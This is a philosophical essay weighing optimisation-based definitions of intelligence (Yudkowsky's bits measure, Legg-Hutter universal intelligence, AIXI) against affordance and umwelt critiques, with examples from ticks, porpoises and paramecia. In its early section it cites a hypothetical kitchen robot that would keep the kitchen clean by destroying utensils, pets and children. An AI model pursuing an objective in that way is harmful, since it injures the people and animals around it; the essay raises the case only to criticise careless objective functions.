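# Is intelligence the optimisation of an objective reality? The affordance-based critique

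## Intelligence as optimisation, and the objection to it

Optimisation is a process that searches for, or pushes towards, outcomes that rank higher by some standard. Many artificial intelligence researchers, economists and philosophers of rationality think of intelligence this way. In their view, an intelligent agent is good at steering the world towards the outcomes it prefers, partly because its picture of the world is accurate. Critics of this view come from ecological psychology (the approach to perception and action that James Gibson founded), theoretical biology, and enactivism, which holds that a living agent brings forth a meaningful world through its activity instead of copying one that already exists. Their central idea is the affordance, a possibility for action that surroundings offer to an agent with particular abilities. What an agent can do depends partly on its own body and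 needs, and the critics argue that the problem it faces also depends on them and is not determined by the world alone.

### A robot in a kitchen

*Reward is not enough* (2022), a critique of the idea that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence, discusses a robot tasked with keeping a kitchen clean. The robot is the agent, and the kitchen, with its utensils, pets and children, is the environment. Suppose the designer describes the kitchen by ten plates, each either clean or dirty. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, which form the state space, the set of situations the model treats as possible and distinct. Swapping a whole plate for an equally clean chipped one doesn't change the state, because the model records only whether each plate is clean. An objective function assigns each outcome a value for the optimiser to increase. Here it could count the clean plates.

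To choose an action *a*, the robot's program takes the value *U*(*s*) of each possible outcome *s*, multiplies it by the probability that *a* leads to *s*, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

The agent then picks the action with the highest total. The probabilities come from a world model, which is information in the agent that can be used to predict the effects of its actions.

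Supporters of reward maximisation argue that a robot pursuing cleanliness would need perception, memory, language and even social skill, since it might have to persuade children to make less mess. *Reward is not enough* replies that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean permanently by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children, so the designer would have to add rules to prevent this. This is a good objection to careless objective functions, but the destructive robot is still optimising, and very effectively. The affordance-based critique targets the set of objects (such as plates), states and actions that the designer fixed before the robot moved.

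The border between robot and kitchen is also a modelling choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that does not know which computable environment it is in. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is a different and more powerful kind of thing than the world it acts on, whereas real agents are part of their environments.

The word "objective" has two unrelated senses here. An objective function can represent any goal, however personal or arbitrary. Objective reality is the world as it is independently of any agent's perceptions, abilities or aims.

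### Two claims

The optimisation view usually combines two claims. The *optimisation claim* is that intelligence consists entirely of optimisation. The *one-world claim* is that a single world, independent of any agent, supplies both the problem an agent must solve and the standard of correctness for its beliefs and solutions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, stated the optimisation claim starkly in his 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He compared human intelligence, natural selection and an imaginary device from a story he was writing, which constrained the future by a purely physical effect, and concluded that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. In his account, an intelligent optimiser has at its centre a model linking actions to outcomes and a utility function, his term for the objective function, over those outcomes. He thought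 this an advance on talk of "achieving goals", which assumes an agent that wants things. His companion essay *Measuring Optimization Power* adds that, given a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes, one can quantify how small a target the process has hit.

One of Yudkowsky's readers, Roko, objected that a fixed set of world states, and a fixed language for describing them, would become outdated as an agent grew more intelligent. Roko also described a toy universe with two states, A and B, and an agent that switches between them for ever. Assigning values to A and B alone cannot explain this behaviour, because if one state is worth more, the agent should stay there, and if the two are worth the same, it has no reason to move. Another commenter suggested assigning the value 1 to the whole history in which A and B alternate and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that every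 agent would then trivially maximise some utility function. The content of the optimisation claim therefore depends partly on the choice of state space. Yudkowsky replied that he did not regard humans as maximisers of expected utility either, but he stood by the general insight.

A more recent statement is *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, and allows that people may define the word differently for other purposes. Because a definition cannot be refuted, critics have to point to something intelligent agents do that it misses. Their main candidate is the framing of problems. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that general intelligence begins when an agent forms or identifies a problem, before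 any attempt to solve it.

The If Anyone Builds It supplement also argues clearly for the one-world claim, or at least for the part about correctness. Suppose a forecaster thinks the sky is 80 per cent likely to be blue. If the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happens, announcing 100 per cent scores 0.8 on average, while an honest 80–20 split scores only 0.68. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast has the best average. Two minds that start from the same information and keep improving under this rule will tend towards the same predictions, because there is "only one reality being predicted". Their goals have no similar reason to converge, and two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled.

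This argument is sound within limits, but the rule can't score anything without a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as blue, grey and black. Bees navigate by the polarisation of skylight, which that list leaves out. Convergence on the answer to a given question doesn't explain where the question came from, and the critics mostly attack that half of the one-world claim.

One can hold either claim without the other. Gibson's followers are firm realists about the environment, and could accept a single objective world while denying that intelligence is optimisation. It might also be that every agent is an optimiser, but each in a world of its own. Weinbaum and Veitas reject both claims. They object that the standard model fixes the agent's environment in advance, so that the agent can discover and respond to the environment's behaviour but can never change its basic character.

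### What the critics mean by "reductionist"

In its neutral sense, a reduction explains one thing entirely in terms of another, as physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The critics use the word as a complaint. BBVA OpenMind's *Is the brain a Computer?*, a piece on ecological psychology, objects to the "reduction" of organisms to machines. Monga's *Cybernetic Materials for a Theory of Intelligent Systems* objects to reducing intelligence to "automated optimisation". Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, apply the term to attempts to explain all of physical reality as computation. They also apply it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to treat living things as if they were agents, which in their view stops short of admitting that living things are agents. Most of these objections rest on the claim that the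 explanation leaves out something real, above all the fact that things matter to an organism.

Yudkowsky would probably agree that his account is a reduction, since its whole appeal for him was that it explained "mind" as a physical process. Jaeger and colleagues say their account of life requires no new forces or fundamental laws, so they do not appeal to anything beyond physics either. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the reduction leaves anything out, and calling it reductionist does not settle that.

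### The paramecium and the porpoise

To show how a problem can depend on the agent that faces it, Jaeger and colleagues use an example from one of them, Walsh. *The Affordance Landscape* (Walsh, 2014) compares how a paramecium and a porpoise swim. A paramecium is a single-celled organism about 200 micrometres long. At that size, water is as thick as corn syrup would be to a human swimmer, and the paramecium screws its way through by beating helical bands of tiny hairs. A porpoise meets almost none of this resistance. It has a tapered body and a strong tail fin on a narrow, muscular stalk, which concentrates the power of each stroke.

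Physicists measure the difference with the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects. It equals an object's speed times its length, divided by the kinematic viscosity of the fluid, which for water is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. A paramecium moving at a millimetre per second has a Reynolds number of roughly 0.2, while a porpoise a metre and a half long, swimming at two metres per second, has one of about three million. The porpoise keeps gliding after it stops beating its tail, but the paramecium stops almost as soon as its hairs stop moving.

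The porpoise and the paramecium have both solved "the problem of locomotion in water", but Walsh argues that what counts as a solution depends on what water is like for a body of that size, not on the water alone. In Gibson's terms, the two meet different affordances, which he defined as what the environment offers an animal "for good or ill". Water affords gliding to the porpoise but not to the paramecium. An open door affords passage to anyone who fits through it, and a toxin gradient is a bad affordance for a bacterium.

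A related term is "umwelt", from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944). An organism's umwelt is the part of its surroundings that it can sense and act on, as the organism experiences it. The viscosity of water is prominent in a paramecium's umwelt but barely present in a porpoise's.

A defender of the one-world claim can accept every detail of this. The Reynolds number is ordinary physics, and anyone who knows the size and speed of a swimmer can work it out. Walsh anticipates this reply. He grants that biologists could improve their existing models by adding such organism-relative quantities, but he thinks the models would still omit purpose. Thick water is an obstacle only to something that is trying to get somewhere. The example therefore shows that the problem varies with the agent. Whether it shows more than that depends on how one defines an affordance, and ecological psychologists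 disagree about the definition (Borowiecki, 2025).

### Selective, relational and plural readings

The critique has three versions, which differ in strength. The mildest, the *selective* reading, holds that agents pick out different parts of one world. Uexküll sometimes described the umwelt this way, as a piece cut out of the surroundings. *Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) shows that thinkers with no objection to machines can easily adopt this reading. Dennett compared an organism's umwelt to the set of situations that a bank of lifts has to distinguish. Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, saw a striking similarity between the operational worlds of a tick and a robot called Herbert. Affordances can also be read selectively. If they are simply dispositions of the environment, as the psychologist Michael Turvey held, then the porpoise and the paramecium respond to different dispositions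 of the same water.

Yudkowsky's *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, another essay from 2008, gives a general way to treat properties of this kind. He notes that people talk of sexiness as if it belonged to the person admired, but it depends on both the admirer and the admired. Once the admirer's standard is specified, all observers can agree on how a given person scores by it. "Easy to glide through" similarly depends on both a body and a fluid. The selective reading therefore does not directly threaten either claim, and many defenders of the optimisation view accept it, giving up only the naive idea that accurate agents must all have the same picture of the world. The optimisation claim is still at some risk, because somebody or something has to do the selecting, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that this cannot itself be optimisation.

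On the *relational* reading, the properties agents act on exist only in the relation between an agent and its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues call affordances "transjective", meaning that they are neither objective features of the physical environment nor subjective ones. *What Animals Can Do* (2024) likewise starts from the mutuality of animals and their surroundings, and contrasts it with the usual picture of an organism interacting with a pre-existing environment.

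Walsh's example of the human hand is a good test case. Some biologists think that bipedal running favoured shorter outer toes and a stronger big toe in our ancestors, and that the fingers and thumb changed too because hands and feet share much of their development. The new hand could grip tools. On Walsh's account, this change put tools into our ancestors' environments without changing the environments at all. On the selective reading, a hand of that shape could always have gripped stones, but no one had such a hand before.

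The relational reading threatens the one-world claim about problems, because there are no opportunities or obstacles to optimise over until there is an agent with abilities and aims. It threatens the idea of an independent standard of correctness much less, since an early human could still be wrong about whether a stone would fit the hand. Yudkowsky's recipe also seems to apply again, because the relation between a hand and a stone is also a fact about the world that contains both. Walsh and his colleagues would answer that abilities, goals and affordances continually change one another, so there is no fixed function to evaluate. If so, the optimisation claim is also in trouble, at least where it assumes that the space of options stays fixed during the search. But mutual dependence alone does not rule out a common world, since predators and prey also change one another and nobody concludes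 that they don't share one.

Only the *plural* reading denies that there is a common world behind the different ones. It draws mainly on the stronger sense of umwelt, a world of experience that each individual constructs for itself. Feiten (2022) considers this sense the heart of Uexküll's project and explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that Uexküll thought the physicist's view from outside allows for one world, while from the inside there are as many worlds as living subjects. None of these worlds, not even the one in which human scientists take their measurements, has a higher metaphysical standing than the others. Enactivist talk of "bringing forth a world" can suggest something similar. Jaeger and colleagues use the phrase too, but they also describe organisms as limited beings in a world that exceeds their grasp, which puts them closer to the relational reading.

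If the plural reading is right, the one-world claim fails completely, and agents share neither a problem nor a standard of correctness. The optimisation claim could survive, with each agent optimising inside its own world. But water is poor evidence for the plural reading, because the comparison works only if the paramecium and the porpoise are in the same substance. Uexküll's theory has a similar difficulty. It begins with stimuli that reach the organism from outside and that its nervous system turns into signs, so it depends on there being something outside the organism. No animal, human or otherwise, can step out of its umwelt. This may limit what it can know of a common world, but showing that no such world exists would take a further argument.

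## How intelligence is scored as optimisation, and what the score takes for granted

People who think of intelligence as optimisation have tried to measure it. Yudkowsky proposed counting the outcomes an agent could have reached, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed averaging an agent's rewards over every environment a computer could simulate. Both methods require someone to decide first which situations count as distinct, how much weight each one gets, and where the agent stops and its environment begins. If these decisions are up to the measurer, the score may be less informative about the agent than it seems.

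### Counting outcomes

Yudkowsky rejects scoring an agent by the average utility of the outcomes it achieves in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves its choices unchanged, so the average utilities of two agents with different goals can't be compared.

His own measure uses only the agent's ranking of outcomes. As *Measuring Optimization Power* explains, one counts the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm:

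optimisation power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Each additional bit means the agent has hit a target half the size. Twenty bits corresponds to about one in a million. In *Optimization*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky applies the idea to a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a car. The Corolla is therefore highly optimised but not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible.

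For a smaller example, suppose the kitchen robot's owner cares about only eight of the ten plates, because the dog eats off the other two. The best outcomes are those in which all eight are clean. Each of the dog's plates can be clean or dirty, so four of the 1,024 possible states qualify, or one in 256. A robot that achieves one of them scores 8 bits.

Suppose a different designer gives the robot a cheaper camera. The robot still sees each of the dog's plates separately, but it grades the dinner plates together as all clean, slightly dirty, dirty or very dirty. This state space has 4 × 4 = 16 states. The four best outcomes are the same as before, but the other 1,020 are now grouped into 12 classes. The robot washes the same plates and leaves the kitchen in the same condition, but its result is now among the best 4 of 16 states, so it scores only 2 bits.

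A defender of the score can reply that the 12 classes differ in size and so should not each count once. Weighting each class by the number of states it contains returns the score to 8 bits, and Yudkowsky allows a weighting, or "measure", on outcomes instead of a simple count. But the defender then has to explain why the original 1,024 states deserved equal weight. One reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also asked Yudkowsky how to choose the measure, since real outcomes are not discrete and nobody can simply count them.

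A partial answer in *Measuring Optimization Power* is that the measure should describe how probable the outcomes would be without any optimisation. Suppose that in a kitchen where nobody tidies up, each dinner plate independently has a one in four chance of being clean at a given moment. All eight are then clean with probability (1/4)⁸, or 2⁻¹⁶, and the robot scores 16 bits with either camera. This is an improvement because one could find out these probabilities by watching untidy kitchens, but it leaves open which comparison to make. Switching off only the robot would give a different score from also removing the parents who sometimes wash up.

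Weighting also can't restore a distinction that the description leaves out, such as the one between whole and chipped plates. Roko made a version of this point in the comments on *Optimization*. Yudkowsky answered that an agent which learns to see the world in new terms usually finds new ways to reach its old goals. For example, people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as candle makers who knew nothing about what lay miles underground. He admitted one exception, where an agent has to restate the goals themselves in the new terms, but set it aside.

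### From optimisation to intelligence

A task can be easy even when very few outputs count as success. Another commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* imagined two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only correct answers are all zeros and all ones. Success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Far more than two outputs qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

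Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a human sees the short solution at once. For a process that tries answers at random and learns only whether each one is right, the first task is harder. He also asked the commenter to imagine a mind that finds singing MP3s effortless. On his account, the measure compares an agent with blind chance and doesn't capture how hard a task is for a particular kind of mind. An ecological psychologist could accept this, but would probably add that this difficulty is most of what we want to know about intelligence.

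A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* made a similar complaint. Finding a number *y* such that *x* + *y* = *z* takes one subtraction, while finding values that make a complicated logical formula true is, as far as anyone knows, intractable in general. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and a pocket calculator then scores as many bits as a machine that could solve every such formula.

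Exhaustive search is a further problem for the score, since a program that tries every possibility will eventually find the best one and get the maximum score. The defence in the same discussion is that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, in a world where time is limited. An AI that someone will destroy in a year scores nothing if it is still searching by then. Accepting this defence means giving up the idea that an algorithm has a fixed amount of optimisation power wherever it runs. The concession is notable because the critics make much the same point about ability in general.

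Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two qualifications to optimisation. "Cross-domain" means that the agent can optimise in many kinds of situation, including by going outside the problem as given. He points out that in real life, taking the opponent's queen off the chessboard by hand is not illegal but creative. This option would not appear in a state space made up of legal chess positions. "Efficient" means that the agent doesn't use too many resources. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which human engineers can't yet build, but Yudkowsky regards it as stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and an entire planet.

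Yudkowsky at first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of his 28 October 2008 essay on the subject, mentions the alternative of dividing by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was "handwaving". A mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion computing operations has the same ratio as one that gets 40 bits from one trillion, but they need not be equally well designed. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind beats another if it does better with the same resources and many pairs can't be ranked.

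### Averaging over every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) sought a definition of intelligence that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and chatbots, and would not depend on "any particular set of senses, environments or goals". They began informally, defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, the agent sends the environment a symbol from a finite list of actions, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the rounds, while always guessing none or always guessing two wins a quarter.

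The agent's result in an environment μ is its expected total reward, *V*(μ), which the definition limits to at most 1. Because there are infinitely many computable environments, the average can't give them all equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give more to simple ones. They measure simplicity by *K*(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The agent's intelligence is then

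Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. Every extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment and not an especially simple one. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the weights track the complexity of environments instead of their difficulty. *Universal Intelligence* defends this choice. An extremely complicated environment is easy if it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. More importantly, Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses, even when this goes badly. In their example, a man points to a ten-dollar note, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note if the answer is yes. After a dozen rounds,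 any sensible player keeps answering yes, unaware that a yes in the thirteenth round will get them shot. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter count that as luck. Their score measures the quality of an agent's bets, and that quality depends on which environments it was reasonable to expect.

The weights also make the "wide range of environments" narrower than it sounds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

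### How the reference machine can change the ranking

Program lengths depend on the machine that runs them. Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. On one machine, the shortest program for the guessing game is 3 bits long and the shortest for the maze is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent P's expected reward is 0.8 in the guessing game and 0.2 in the maze, and agent Q's is the reverse. P scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106, while Q scores 0.2/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.05. A second machine has built-in instructions that are useful for mazes, and on it the two lengths are swapped. Q now scores 0.106 and P scores 0.05, although neither agent behaves any differently.

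Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They cite the theorem that switching machines adds at most a constant to any program's length, because one can always write an interpreter that runs the old machine's programs on the new one. But adding a constant number of bits changes the weights by a constant factor, which can be large. A 20-bit interpreter can shrink a weight by a factor of about a million. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter admit that agents' relative intelligence can change with the machine, but a few lines later they state that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria", which is hard to square with the admission.

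Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, which chooses its actions using a universal prior, the same kind of weights over environments that the intelligence score uses. AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the score share a reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that when the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily bad.

One of their constructions applies to an AIXI that counts only the rewards from its first *m* moves. It uses a machine on which every program begins with *m* extra digits that scramble the agent's moves. Each environment has 2^*m* versions of equal length, one for every way of scrambling. When AIXI averages over them, every sequence of moves has the same expected reward, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

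The other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more disturbing. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves in the ordinary way as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, it enters what they call hell, where it gets zero reward for ever. If AIXI gives this environment about 99 per cent of its credence and the ordinary mixture of environments the remaining 1 per cent, departing from the policy can bring an expected reward of no more than about 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. Experience can't correct the mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that never disobeys. With a suitable prior of this kind, AIXI would stick to a method that predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, even though flipping a coin would get half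 of them right.

An AIXI built on one machine can therefore come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter's result also limits the argument for convergence in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, where two forecasters who keep improving end up with the same predictions about the sky. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action correctly. The dogmatic AIXI is right about everything it goes on to see, and wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently. The forecasters get the same evidence because they look at the same sky, but agents that choose what to look at may get different evidence, so two of them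 could permanently disagree about a world they share.

### What defenders can reply

The simplest reply is that these machines are freakish and that we should use a simple one instead. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal Turing machine with the fewest states. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they did not prove this. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. This requirement also excludes fewer machines than one might hope. With the numbers used above, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only about 7 bits to run ordinary programs.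 The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the favoured policy, which can be very short if the policy is "do nothing".

AIXI fails because it explores too little, so a second solution is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, that deliberately explores more. In every computable environment, its average performance approaches the best still available to it, whatever the reference machine. But an agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where all actions are equally bad, because no better performance is then available. BayesExp also has to try things that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and an animal that did this would not last long.

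The reply I find most convincing in principle gives up some generality. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests conditioning the complexity measure on knowledge of the world, so that environments resembling ours have shorter descriptions and get more weight. The dogmatic hell would then get very little weight, since nothing we know suggests that inaction is the only way to avoid eternal punishment.

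Calculating an actual score requires some choice of this sort anyway, since no program can compute *K* exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The drawback is that the score now measures how well an agent would do in environments like ours, which is close to what an ecological psychologist would say it should measure.

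### Whether being an optimiser is a fact about a system

Both scores assume that someone has already found an optimiser to score. Yudkowsky's test for an optimiser is whether mentioning the system's goals shortens the description of what it does. Predicting that Deep Blue will win a game is much easier than predicting its moves, so it helps to treat the machine as trying to win. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads does not shorten the description. *Measuring Optimization Power* accepts that this test depends on who is making the predictions. A sufficiently powerful mind could follow the workings of a human brain as we follow those of a clock, and would not need to mention goals.

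It can also be unclear which system to credit for a result. A commenter on *Optimization* said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could probably build only a litter. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" and not just of optimisers. Building a nuclear power station, for example, requires an economy and a history of science as well as engineers.

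Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, has offered a definition that avoids the question of credit. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, and gets back on course when something disturbs it. Builders, timber and a half-finished house can be treated as a single optimising system, because if a storm knocks down a wall, the builders put it back up. This avoids having to decide where the agent ends, although someone must still specify the targets and disturbances before an experiment can test whether the system recovers. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also satisfies the definition, so it can't serve as a definition of intelligence without some further condition.

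Flint has also warned against relying too heavily on the agent model, in which an agent and a separate environment exchange observations and actions. He thinks it is such a good abstraction that people have forgotten it is one, much as engineers might forget that refrigerators are not ideal heat pumps after modelling them that way for long enough. With only one model, it is hard to tell the features of the world from the features of the model. He does not conclude that agents are an illusion, since anyone who wants to predict the Earth's future should pay attention to its eight billion humans, whatever model they use.

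Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further. They argue that any measurement of agency requires a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments on four matters:

- **The boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In reinforcement learning, moving the boundary can even change which policy is optimal.
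- **The source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall does not knock itself over. Formal methods for drawing this distinction start from a list of causal variables, and a different list can make an agent appear or disappear.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°. A reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with any behaviour whatsoever.
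- **Adaptation.** A fixed table that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the table counts.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. The argument makes a good case that one can't answer the question "Is this thermostat an agent?" without such commitments. They also call the commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim, because a measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train going at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. But physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and there is no such rule yet for agency.

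Some frames predict better than others, and the person who chooses a frame doesn't decide how well it predicts. If we take the thermostat's goal to be keeping the room at 20°, we can predict that the heating will come on when someone opens a window. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock might have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, but this predicts nothing we didn't already know. They mention predictive and explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing a frame, but leave open which principle is best.

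### Is intelligence like momentum or like fitness?

A related debate is about how exact a theory of intelligence could be. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used the phrase "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define in a short formula, than like evolutionary fitness. Fitness is a useful idea, but no one can write down the fitness function of an actual organism. Each individual starts life nearer to some food sources than others, so strictly speaking each has its own environment.

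One reply to Ngo was that the comparison with fitness is fair but doesn't matter much. Biologists gained a great deal from evolutionary theory even though its central quantity is messy, and a theory of intelligence might be valuable in the same way. Others answered that exactness does matter, because people can build on an exact theory without worrying that errors will pile up. Satellite navigation relies on relativity, but it is hard to name an everyday technology that relies on a mathematical account of some animal's fitness. Ngo later restated his doubt, suggesting that some concepts make sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. One rabbit can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" may mean nothing, and the same may be true of perfect rationality.

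Leike and Hutter's results fit this last suggestion fairly well. AIXI, which was supposed to be the perfect agent, is perfect only relative to a particular machine. A measure can still be useful for less capable agents. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought it made no sense to call the definition of a vague concept right or wrong. He asked whether it was satisfactory, meaning close enough to ordinary usage, exact, simple and fruitful for science. Zoologists, for example, replaced the old idea of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one because it was more fruitful. By this standard, a score that depends on a frame might be satisfactory as long as people state the frame.

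### Why dependence on a frame does not make the score arbitrary

A score would be free of any frame if it ranked agents in the same order on every reference machine. One agent would be certain to outrank another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do this when the class includes all computable environments. For any agent and any rival that beats it somewhere, they construct a "buddy" environment, which waits until the two would act differently and from then on rewards only the agent. A reference machine that gives this environment enough weight reverses the ranking, so even a program that always presses the same button can outrank a brilliant scientist.

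Hardly anyone believes that all computable environments matter equally, which would make the score arbitrary. In any kitchen where water removes grease and plates stay where the robot puts them, a robot that washes the plates will end up with more clean ones than a robot that spins in circles, so it will score higher however those kitchens are weighted. Once the class of environments, the boundary and the goal are fixed, the result is as objective as the height of a table. Yudkowsky's point about two-place words applies to his own measure too. On this account, intelligence is a relation between several things, and the argument from frame-dependence shows that people often leave some of them unspecified.

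The formulas give no reason to fill in their blanks one way instead of another. Legg and Hutter's definition starts with a list of actions that someone has already written down, but a robot with wheels and a gripper can do different things in a kitchen from a housefly. A defender of the one-world claim will say that the actual world settles which environments matter, but that still leaves open which actions to list.

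## How an agent's body and abilities determine what it can act on

No designer lists an animal's possible actions, as one can for a robot. The critics argue that the animal's body largely determines them by limiting what it can notice and do. The idea is almost a century old, and experimenters have since measured these limits.

### The tick's three cues

The best-known example comes from von Uexküll (2010), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a short book that first appeared in German in 1934. After mating, a female tick climbs to the tip of a branch and waits for a mammal to pass underneath. She is blind and deaf, and finds her way up through a general sensitivity to light in her skin. Three cues guide what she does next:

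1. The smell of butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of all mammals, makes her let go and fall.
2. The touch of hair, if she lands on an animal, makes her run about.
3. Warmth, at the first bare patch of skin, makes her bore in and drink.

The female tick has no sense of taste. When experimenters offered ticks liquids other than blood through an artificial membrane, the ticks drank anything at the right temperature. A tick that falls on something cold has missed her host and has to climb back up. She feeds only once, then drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

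Von Uexküll called each of these steps a functional cycle. A property of the object gives the animal a cue, the cue sets off a movement, and the movement changes the situation so that the animal no longer responds to that cue. When the tick falls onto hair, the feel of the hair replaces the smell as her cue, and warmth then replaces the feel of the hair. The chain leads her to food only because things that smell of butyric acid are usually hairy and warm as well, though she doesn't need to know this.

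A waiting tick responds to only three cues from a mammal. The mammal has hundreds of other effects on its surroundings, and a forest has far more, but the tick does not respond to the trees, the birdsong or the colour of the deer. If each cue is either present or absent, the three can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 situations, so the tick's state space is much smaller than the kitchen robot's. Von Uexküll thought having so few cues was useful because it makes the tick's actions more certain.

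Physiologists of Uexküll's day saw the tick as a chain of reflexes, and therefore as a machine. Uexküll accepted that there were three reflexes but thought the real question was why these three effects, out of hundreds, should be cues at all. Most biologists would now answer that ticks which dropped at the smell of butyric acid got fed and left offspring. Uexküll could not give this answer because, as Feiten notes, he rejected Darwin's account of adaptation. The Darwinian answer fits the optimisation view fairly well, although it places the search in evolution rather than in the tick.

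### The oak and the astronomer

The tick example supports only the selective reading, on which animals pick out different parts of one world. Von Uexküll wanted to make a stronger claim. He described an oak that is a few cords of timber to a forester, a roof to the fox whose den lies among its roots, and a wicked face to a little girl who believes in gnomes. Its wood is hard to most animals, but an ichneumon wasp easily pushes her egg-laying tube through it. He thought that adding up all these characteristics would produce chaos.

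He then applied the same reasoning to scientists. The astronomer's universe of distant suns is a tiny part of nature that fits human capacities. A physicist studying light finds only waves, while a physiologist studying vision finds colours with their own laws. On this view, the colours are as real as the waves, and no umwelt is privileged, not even the scientist's. He believed that a single Nature supports all the umwelten, but that no subject could ever know it.

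The oak example doesn't prove this. "Hard" and "soft" would contradict each other only if they described the wood alone. The same wood can be soft for a wasp's egg-laying tube and hard for a human thumb, and an engineer could explain why.

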